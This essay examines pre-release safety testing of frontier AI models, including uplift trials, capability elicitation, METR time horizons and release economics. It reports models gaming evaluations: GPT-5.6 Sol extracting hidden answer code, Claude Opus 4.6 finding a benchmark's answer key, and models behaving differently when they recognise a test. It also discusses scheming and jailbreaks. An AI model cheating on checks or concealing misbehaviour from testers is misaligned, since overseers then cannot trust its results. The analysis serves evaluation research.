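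Results also depend on which people testers choose, whether those people can use the internet and whether they have a reason to try hard. The laboratory trial shows that a result can mislead without a proper comparison. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult for novices, because people usually learn it from a mentor. Almost 70% of the group with AI succeeded, which might have looked alarming if the researchers had tested only that group, but more than half of the people without AI succeeded too.

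Comparing a new model with an earlier one is much easier, since testers can run the same tests on both and see what has changed. This is often enough for a model that is clearly weaker than one already on the market. It is less reassuring for the most capable models, because perhaps no one has established how much the earlier model helps people.

### Testing the safeguards separately

Once testers know what a model can do, they need to find out how much of that the safeguards block. If they tested only the finished product, they couldn't tell a harmless model from a dangerous one with good filters, and the two need different levels of protection against theft.

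Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 show why it helps to examine each layer of protection. When the model worked as an agent without the extra safeguards it has in normal use, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison and was the most willing to help with legitimate security work. Anthropic was therefore relying heavily on its other safeguards. It tested these against jailbreaks, which are techniques for tricking a model into giving forbidden help, and found none of critical severity.

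Developers must also decide how much harmless work to block to stop harmful requests. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks used for hacking while it tried to reduce false alarms. Most cybersecurity tasks go to the older Opus 4.8 instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). A wide margin makes sense at launch because a company can relax a filter later.

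### Deciding on Claude Opus 5.5

The company then decides whether its tests rule out that the model has reached the threshold, show that it has, or leave the matter uncertain. In 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give people dangerous help with weapons, so it released the model under stronger protections known as ASL-3, according to a summary of its *System card*. Treating an uncertain result as a positive one burdens honest users if the model turns out to be harmless, but if the company waits for proof of danger, that proof might be an attack.

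Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. It treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, meaning it assumed the model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones. It based this largely on a comparison with the most capable model it had released, which comes in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes Claude Fable 5.1 as the form for general use, with additional safeguards in areas such as biology, and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with a different level of safeguards.

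Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's chemical and biological tests. Anthropic had already decided that Mythos 5.1 hadn't reached CB-2, because weaknesses limited its ability to replace scarce human experts. Opus 5.5 hadn't improved on several of those weaknesses, so Anthropic reached the same conclusion about it and then released it with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1.

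The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. A company can use one to argue that a new model is safe because it is weaker than a model that needed no safeguards, or because it is about as capable as a model that was safe with particular safeguards and will have the same safeguards. Anthropic made the second argument. It could instead have tested Opus 5.5 directly for a skill whose absence experts think holds attackers back, or simulated a large part of an attack, as Hong and colleagues did. Either would have given more direct evidence about the model, but would probably have taken longer.

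According to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet*, Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 comparable to Mythos 5.1 in biology and hacking, so it restricted the model more tightly than it had Opus 5 at launch. Organisations can apply for access through a Life Sciences Verification Program if the restrictions hinder their biological research.

Reaching a threshold doesn't determine exactly how strict the safeguards must be. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company still barred work such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons.

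The weakness of Anthropic's method is that any mistake about the earlier model carries over to the new one. Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It brought in stronger protections for Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold, but in this case it had some uncertainty about CB-2 and still didn't treat that threshold as reached. Anthropic may have had more doubt in one case than the other, but readers should be able to see how much doubt would have changed the decision.

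If each model is only modestly better than the last, a company could keep concluding that nothing important has changed until a model is well past the threshold. Anthropic partly guarded against this by checking whether particular weaknesses remained, which is better than comparing total scores. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted similar reasoning when Anthropic applied it to that model, but he complained that models had already reached the top of the company's autonomy tests, leaving the company to go "on vibes". Occasionally running an expensive human trial on a recent model, even after its release, would give later comparisons a firmer baseline.

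### Publishing the results

Finally, the company publishes a system card, which describes the tests and explains its decisions. Publishing the methods and scores lets other researchers look for mistakes and compare models from different companies. But a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could be useful to someone trying to build one, and later models may learn the answers to any test questions that appear online. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of virology and security specialists consider such risks before they published. The board also included representatives of two of the trial's funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum.

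Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and gave its system card the same date. A card published with the model can describe the version customers get, but nobody outside the company can challenge its reasoning until the model is in use. Frontier Design and METR did test Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Other experts could have challenged Anthropic's argument about CB-2 before the release if the company had published a draft a week or two earlier, with the hazardous details removed.

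## What a pre-release test can and cannot establish

Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 hadn't reached the company's threshold for new chemical or biological weapons, partly because the model still had certain weaknesses. Weaknesses are harder to interpret than strengths. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can break into that network. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, in which case someone else may succeed with it after the release.

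Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they argue that testers can establish a lower bound on a model's ability (it can do at least this much) and could, with enough effort, judge how far a current model would help people misuse it. But they think testers can't establish an upper bound, reliably predict what future models will do, show that a model is safe when it acts on its own, or find dangers that nobody has thought to look for. They also think more thorough testing of the same kind won't remove these limits. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports these claims, though testers can sometimes establish a rough upper bound that is good enough for a decision.

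### Lower and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart's best evidence about upper bounds comes from CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. Researchers on another project, Naptime, then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them in several. The first score was therefore not an upper bound on what the model could do.

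The AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it was far from being able to claim that it could draw out nearly all the capabilities a motivated attacker could get from a model. It still had this difficulty in 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview's performance kept improving with more tokens up to the institute's limit.

Small shortcomings in a test can also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, imagine a test with nine features, such as the tools and reasoning settings, each of which brings out only 90% of what it could. If the losses multiply, the test shows 39% of the model's full ability. They acknowledge that in practice the features interact, so one can partly make up for another.

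Gringras and Salahshoor also searched for academic papers that tested language models and found 18,574. Where they could make the comparison, the median paper had used a model well behind the best one available at the time, by about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was much smaller in the few papers that gave the date of their tests. Yet roughly half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A published finding that AI can't do something may therefore show only that an older model, set up in one particular way, didn't do it. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the experiments with newer models, so they don't know how many of the conclusions would change.

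For misuse, testers need to discover more of what a model can do than attackers will, not everything it could ever do. Developers can give them an advantage by providing a version without safety training or letting them train the model further on dangerous tasks. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could do this in principle, but think it extremely likely that current tests miss important dangers. If the weights become public, testers lose their advantage, because attackers can then do the same things and have years to do them.

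### What ten attempts can show

When the AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated company network, the model succeeded in three. The best estimate of its success rate is 30%, but the exact 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%, so ten attempts can't establish whether the model would succeed most of the time or only rarely.

A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a substantial true success rate. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail ten times in a row in about one test out of 20, so ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

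In the institute's tests, the later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts at the same network. If both versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time. The later version's success on the industrial network, where the first version had failed, is stronger evidence of improvement, because even one success there would prove that the model could do it.

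An attacker may also get many more attempts than a tester. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts. It has about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test, but an attacker who tries 100 times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that a failed attack doesn't alert the victim.

In practice, repeated attempts at one task are often far from independent. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. Testers who ran one task 100 times would learn a lot about that task but very little about how the model would do on the others, so they need many different tasks as well as many attempts.

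### Faults that appear once in 10,000 uses

Testers need only one success to show that a model has an ability, but they need a very large number of tests to show that it hardly ever does something harmful. If a fault occurs once in every 10,000 uses, testers have about a 1% chance of seeing it in 100 tests. If people use the model a million times after release, the fault should appear about 100 times.

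Testers would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses. As a rough rule, if they run *n* tests and see no fault, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 clean tests, for example, the fault could still occur in nearly 1% of uses.

A company can run 30,000 short automated tests, but far fewer tests of long tasks. METR's standard assessment involves around 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one or two weeks. It would have about a 10% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

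These calculations also assume that the tests are a fair sample of how people will use the model. If a fault appears only in conversations that last for weeks, even a million short tests will miss it.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure describes a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because scores on ordinary tests are a poor guide to what a model can do in practice. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that METR expects the model to have a 50% chance of completing. It isn't the time the model itself spends working, which is usually several times shorter on the tasks it completes.

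METR starts by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. With *b* at 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

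METR's time horizon is better at showing how fast models are improving than exactly how capable one model is. METR treats the times humans take to complete its tasks as exact, though they come from a small number of people and are sometimes only estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for this uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time of horizons always changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were consistently wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A model with a measured horizon of 10 hours might really have one of about 4 hours or 23. Such an error matters little for forecasting progress, but it could mislead a company deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

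Each doubling of the time horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes, length has almost no effect on how hard the task is for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

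A rough measurement can be good enough when a model is far below the level that would cause concern. In 2025 METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. It judged that the model was unlikely to be dangerous through automating AI research or spreading out of human control. Even the top of that range is less than a day's work, so METR could have been wrong about the exact figure without changing its conclusion. This is a stronger practical upper bound than Barnett and Thiergart's argument might suggest is possible. But it holds only if nobody finds a way to improve the model enough to reach the level of concern, and each new model starts closer to that level.

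### When the tasks become too easy

A test is saturated when the best models complete nearly all of it. Testers can then tell that a model is very capable, but not how much more capable it is than the last one. METR's tasks were nearly saturated by March 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

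Adding longer tasks helps, but METR has to know how long people take to do them, and timing even one expert on a month-long task is expensive. When it expanded its collection in January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

In November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This is valuable evidence that models are still weaker at work requiring judgement than at work a computer can check. But METR's staff had to score the designs by hand, so tests like this will be slower to run and easier to dispute.

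### How cheating changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three very different estimates for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy to get a better score. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

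The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that this puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, whereas the highest estimate equals nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Leaving the cheating out instead removed all the results for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

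None of these treatments is right for every purpose. A model that finds the answer to a programming task hasn't shown that it can write the program, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its programming ability. Counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might have been able to write the program but found an easier way. A model that gets information its testers meant to hide has also shown some skill at getting around restrictions, which is relevant to whether it is dangerous.

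METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, both of which suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion was reasonable, but METR's own test hadn't established it.

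### A threshold inside the range of uncertainty

A similar problem arose with Anthropic's threshold for AI research. Anthropic has said it will have certain protections in place by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In August 2026 the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, which puts the threshold near the middle of the range.

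Cotra thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz. She and Anthropic could both have been right, because Anthropic made its statement in August and METR's estimate describes October. METR attributed only about 80% of the speed-up to AI, so someone could also accept its best estimate and still say that AI alone hadn't doubled the pace.

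Outsiders can't settle the matter because they haven't seen the most important evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed that evidence from the public report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A company that sets a threshold should therefore also say what it will do when the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the threshold has been crossed.

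### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. In one, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of how well models research difficult questions on the web. The model guessed which test it was taking from the style of the questions, then found and used the answer key.

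This kind of recognition doesn't always show up in what a model writes, so Anthropic also looked for signs of it in a model's internal activity. It found them in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in 16% of a test of destructive coding, and in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic study them. This shows that the model represented tests differently from ordinary use, but not that this changed its behavior.

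Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, come closer to showing that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. The researchers trained a model to act covertly less often. It did, but it also became more aware of its situation. When they suppressed its reasoning about being tested, it acted covertly more often. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the test.

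Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score can't reveal a gap between how a model behaves in tests and in ordinary use. Two models might each face equal numbers of situations that look like tests and situations that look like ordinary use. Model A behaves safely in every test-like situation and in none of the others, while model B behaves safely half the time in both. Both would average 50%, so their averages wouldn't distinguish them even if testers ran the same mixture a million times. If the testers used only test-like situations, model A would score 100%.

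Testers have to measure the two settings separately and subtract one rate from the other. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference the evaluation differential:

differential = rate in tests − rate in use

In their invented example, a company will accept a model only if it schemes, or pursues hidden aims, in no more than 10% of cases. The model appears to pass, with a rate of 5% in tests. But suppose other evidence suggests a differential of −20 percentage points, meaning that the rate in tests is 20 points lower than the rate in use. The rate in use would then be 25%, well over the limit.

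Some test results remain useful even if a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. If a model completes a cyberattack in a test, it can do so under those conditions. If testers have good evidence that their test provokes more bad behaviour than ordinary use does, they can treat the rate they measure as an upper bound on the rate in ordinary use. Low rates of deception or deliberate underperformance are the results most likely to mislead, because a model can suppress those behaviours when it recognises a test.

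Testers can estimate the difference between a model's behavior in tests and in ordinary use by giving the same version of the model the same task in a typical test format and in a realistic one. This is hard to do well, because a model may detect signs of a test that people miss, and ordinary use varies enormously. Some tasks have no natural equivalent outside a test, and Vishwarupe and colleagues say that testers should report the difference for these tasks as unknown.

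Reading a model's reasoning can provide further evidence. For GPT-5, METR had AI review the model's reasoning and asked OpenAI for assurances about how it had built and tested the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), these helped it judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart's strongest claims concern tests that only observe what a model does, so they only partly apply to METR's approach. But this approach works only if the model's reasoning is informative and the developer is honest.

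Clean results may also become harder to interpret as models improve. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would have to consider whether the model was safer or had learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release test can't settle this, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

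### Future models and dangers nobody tested for

Companies test today's models for "precursor" abilities, simpler skills that should appear before dangerous ones, hoping to learn how long they have before a dangerous model arrives. Barnett and Thiergart object that these skills might appear only shortly before the dangerous ones, or at the same time.

Earlier models' progress in hacking gave a little warning. Claude Opus 4.6 got halfway through the AI Security Institute's simulated attack only months before Mythos Preview completed it, so defenders who waited until a model had clearly succeeded at part of an attack had little time to prepare.

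Forecasts of general progress can also fail quickly. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March she thought this was much too low. Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate of the time horizon had risen from about 5 hours to about 12. Cotra knew the tests unusually well and had already allowed for the possibility that progress was speeding up.

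Skill at testing doesn't help with a danger that nobody considers. OpenAI didn't test GPT-4o for sycophancy before launch, so good results on other tests couldn't have ruled it out. Barnett and Thiergart expect this problem to grow because models learn very differently from the way people do. A model trained on genetic data as well as text, for instance, might identify biological threats that human specialists would miss.

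### From a capability to harm in the world

A test that accurately measures what a model can do still doesn't measure the harm the model will cause. The AI Security Institute says it can't turn test results into risk assessments without detailed models of how harm would happen. In 2024, it considered the science too immature to certify that a system was safe.

Suppose a model completes a simulated cyberattack in 30% of attempts, and 1,000 criminals each want to use it for one attack. Safeguards stop 95% of them, leaving 50. If their attacks work as often as the simulated ones did, 15 would succeed against unprotected targets. If only a fifth of real targets have the necessary weakness, three would succeed.

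If hospitals and other targets repair half of those weaknesses, the expected number falls to 1.5. If someone steals the weights and removes the safeguards, it rises to 60. If better scaffolding doubles the model's success rate after release, each of these totals doubles. The test measured only the original 30%, which was the same in each case. Real attackers also differ in skill and try more than once, so a serious estimate would also need evidence about them.

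People may get less from a model than its test scores suggest, as Hong and colleagues' novices did in the laboratory. The difference also appears in ordinary work. METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real jobs, and it has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer checks it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate that the tasks models can complete 80% of the time are 33 times longer in tests than in real work at OpenAI, and 41 times longer than in real work at Google.

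If Naam is right, AI is much further from automating research or office work than tests suggest. It would be risky to assume the same about hacking. Much real work is difficult for AI because it is hard to tell whether the result is good, but an attacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked. A company therefore needs separate evidence about each harm it fears.

The table shows how far tests before release can support various claims about a model.

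| Claim about the model | Support from tests | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| It can complete this task in this setup | Yes | At least one verified success |
| It does better than an earlier model on these tasks | Yes | The same setup and enough attempts at enough tasks |
| It is below a dangerous level of ability | With assumptions | Strong elicitation, and a gap larger than later tools could close |
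| Attackers won't get dangerous help from it | With assumptions | Testers who find more than attackers will, and secure weights |
| A particular fault occurs in less than one use in 10,000 | With assumptions | About 30,000 tests without that fault, under conditions like ordinary use |
| It behaves as well in use as in tests | With assumptions | Separate measurements of the same tasks in both settings |
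| It lacks an ability under every possible setup | No | Nobody can try every setup |
| It has no dangers beyond those tested | No | Testers can't look for dangers they haven't imagined |
| Its successor won't be dangerous | No | Abilities may appear suddenly or without warning |
| Its release will cause little harm | No | Evidence about attackers, safeguards and society's defences |

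## Whether more is learned by using a technology or by waiting

No test can show in advance that releasing a model will do little harm, so a company can either release it and watch what happens or hold it back and hope to learn more in the meantime. Economists have studied this choice mathematically and reached opposite conclusions, mostly because they assume different things about how people discover harm.

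### The value of keeping a choice open

While society waits, it goes without the technology's benefits. Waiting can still be worthwhile if bad news about the technology might arrive in the meantime and people would find it hard to stop using it. Starting now would then mean giving up the chance to decide later with better information, and economists call the value of that chance "option value". People would lose little by starting now if they could drop a harmful technology at once.

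Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this idea to a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and an industry that has switched may be unable to switch back. In their example, schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

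Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. The best plan is therefore for industries to switch gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage, with the others following as people become more confident.

In an example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the new technology will cause a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. The damage in each industry would be one to five times what the industry produces, and half of the industries that had adopted the technology couldn't switch back. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, the best plan takes about 40 years to bring the new technology to every industry.

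If the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, the best plan takes almost 60 years. The better technology spreads more slowly because it also does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay loses only a small part of enormous long-run gains. This holds only if a disaster would destroy more than the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

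In this example, people learn little from a short wait. The assumed 20% chance of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years, but after three quiet months it is still 19.8%. If a disaster would typically appear within one year instead of 20, three quiet months would lower the chance to about 16%. The example is therefore a much better argument for spreading a technology through the economy over decades than for holding back one AI model for a few months.

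Without regulation, companies adopt a technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Riskier industries may also adopt it before safer ones. A social media company, for instance, might profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. A single tax on all users of the technology would slow everyone down but wouldn't correct the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous industries from using it until the risk looks low enough and letting the rest decide for themselves.

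### If people discover harm only through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how few industries use the technology. They think this is reasonable because people can recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, but leave that possibility for later work.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) distinguishes "lab learning", in which researchers can find a harm before anyone adopts the technology, from "learning by doing", in which people discover it only through use. When people learn by doing, a delay postpones the discovery of harm along with the benefits. Learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, a conclusion that Gans (2025) kept in the published version.

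Laboratory testing works best when a product behaves much the same inside and outside the laboratory, as many drugs and building materials do. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product, because a trial can then make the product look more or less harmful than it is. A short trial might find that AI makes students' work harder to assess and discourages them from studying, but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a trial and change people's behaviour only later.

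Gans's conclusion about early release depends partly on whether people can reverse their adoption of a technology. If they can, learning by doing is a reason to adopt more of it now. If they can't, learning by doing makes an optimistic regulator more cautious, since good news may soon justify going further. A pessimistic regulator may become more willing to allow a little use, because otherwise it would never find out whether its pessimism was wrong.

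### A two-year example

Suppose a company has an AI model that would bring society a benefit of 10 a year for two years. There is a 30% chance that it would also do damage of 40 a year, for a net loss of 30 a year. The harm shows up only when people use the model, but a year of use is certain to reveal it, and the company can then withdraw the model. For simplicity, a benefit next year counts as much as one this year.

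If the company releases the model now, the expected result for the first year is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30, or −2. In the second year, the company keeps the model available only if it has proved harmless, so the expected result is 0.7 × 10, or 7, which brings the total to 5.

If the company waits a year, it learns nothing. Releasing the model for the remaining year would still have an expected result of −2, so the company never releases it and the total is 0. Releasing early has an expected total of 5, despite an expected loss of 2 in the first year, because the company learns in that year whether a second year is worthwhile.

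If the only change is that a year of testing would reveal the harm without a release, the company that waits gives up the first year and releases the model in the second only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth 7, compared with 5 for releasing immediately.

Waiting is also better if harm still appears only in use but the company can't undo the release. A harmful model then keeps doing damage through the second year whatever the company does. Early release is worth −2 in each year, or −4 in total, so the company does better never to release the model.

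The table gives the totals for these cases, and for the same cases with a 20% chance of harm.

| How people discover harm | Can the company undo the release? | 30% chance: release now | 30% chance: wait | 20% chance: release now | 20% chance: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Yes | 5 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Through tests as well | Yes | 5 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Only through use | No | −4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
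| Through tests as well | No | −4 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

Waiting is the better choice in three of the four cases if the chance of harm is 30%, but in only one if it is 20%. People who agree about everything else could easily disagree by that much about the chance of harm, which would lead them to opposite conclusions about whether to wait.

Better defences matter even more in this example. If hospitals, software companies and others could halve the damage from 40 to 20, early release would be the better choice in all four cases, even with a 30% chance of harm. Gans also points out that reducing the damage reduces the value of learning about it, because a society that can cope with a harm has less need to know in advance whether it is coming.

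The company could also release the model to only some people. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm in the first year equals the share of people who use the model. On that assumption, in the third row with a 20% chance of harm, releasing the model to two thirds of people is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for a full release and 2 for waiting. A partial release gives the company a good chance of discovering a harm while leaving fewer people stuck with a harmful model.

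This is a good argument for staged access, but it depends on the first users revealing the harm as readily as anyone else would. If the first users are vetted security companies, the developer may learn about technical faults but very little about what criminals would do.

### Approval, testing and liability

The company discussed so far is assumed to do whatever is best for society, but a real company may learn that its product is harmful and keep selling it because other people suffer the damage. A regulator could require approval or tests, but Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that neither is enough to produce the best outcome for society. If testing is cheap, they recommend combining it with liability, so that developers must pay for the harm their systems do to others.

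A company that must test its product but won't have to pay for any damage has little reason to look hard for problems or to act on them. Liability gives it a reason to fix or withdraw the product, provided it expects to pay.

Liability also has a weakness, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion releases a product with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most 1% of its $10 billion, or $100 million. It might well take that risk for a profit of $500 million. In another version of the paper, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023) find that liability alone also falls short, but that combining it with mandatory beta testing works even when the law limits what developers have to pay.

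Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) changed their recommendation in the May 2026 version of their paper, which proposes a policy with two stages. The regulator first decides whether a company may release its system immediately or must try it in a sandbox, a limited trial under supervision. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company should release the system publicly or withdraw it.

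They prefer this to a tax equal to the expected damage, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't tell what each one believes. A tax that would stop a worried developer might not stop one who was sure the product would succeed. The two-stage policy doesn't require the regulator to know developers' beliefs, but it works only if the trial reveals the harm.

Economists disagree about how to classify a beta test, which falls between laboratory testing and general use. Gans puts it closer to lab learning because it doesn't require adoption in the market. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, two economists at MIT, count it as learning by doing. A few thousand testers might show an AI company the same harmful software faults as a hundred million users would, but probably not the same harmful changes in how people vote or find work.

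### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People usually learn about a technology both by using it and as time passes. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two in *Technology Speed Limits*. They imagine a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, though nobody knows which. The more of it there is, the greater the benefit or harm.

A company decides at each date how far to scale the technology, where scaling can mean developing it further or deploying it more widely. The company can stop scaling up, but it can't scale back down. It learns both by scaling and as time passes, and it may know things that the regulator doesn't. It also gains more than society does if the technology works, or suffers less if it doesn't, so it tends to want to scale faster.

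Koh and Sanguanmoo allow the two kinds of learning to depend on each other. Suppose a product harms one user in 100,000, and only after several years. A long trial with 1,000 people would probably miss the harm, and so would a month of use by 100 million. New information can also change how we interpret earlier evidence. An odd result in a small trial may look like chance until the same problem appears in wider use.

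The regulator uses an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale the technology by each date. Below the cap, the company is free to do as it likes, with no tax. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and changes its plans as it learns. For example, it might allow a million users this quarter and plan to allow ten million in the next, but keep the limit at one million if serious problems appeared.

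The first theorem is that no other rule of the kind they study gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the company privately learns and however far its interests differ from society's in the ways described. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than to choose the speed itself. If the company knows more, it may choose to go slower than the cap. Since it cares less about the harm than society does, or more about the gains, any danger that makes it slow down would make society want it to slow down too.

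The second theorem shows that if the company can scale the technology to only finitely many levels, then among rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one that the regulator would never have reason to replace. Koh and Sanguanmoo call such a rule "time-consistent". If a rule is not time-consistent, a company could ignore it in the hope that the regulator would change it later.

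*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) explains why a regulator might need a firm limit and not just a tax. It considers rare, extreme harms, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology. Each month without a disaster makes the company a little more confident that the technology is safe. The company is right to update its beliefs, but it may become just confident enough to continue when society, with the same information, would prefer to stop. Under a simple tax, the company can continue until the damage is very large, whereas a limit stops it at a known point.

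In the basic version of the speed limit, the only benefit of waiting is information. Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider what happens if people use the time to reduce the harm, by passing laws, developing vaccines or doing AI safety research. They model this as a chance that a harmful technology becomes beneficial while society waits. The chance does not grow as the technology is used more widely, and it may shrink, because harms may be harder to fix once a technology is everywhere. Waiting then has a second benefit, and the best rule is still an adaptive speed limit.

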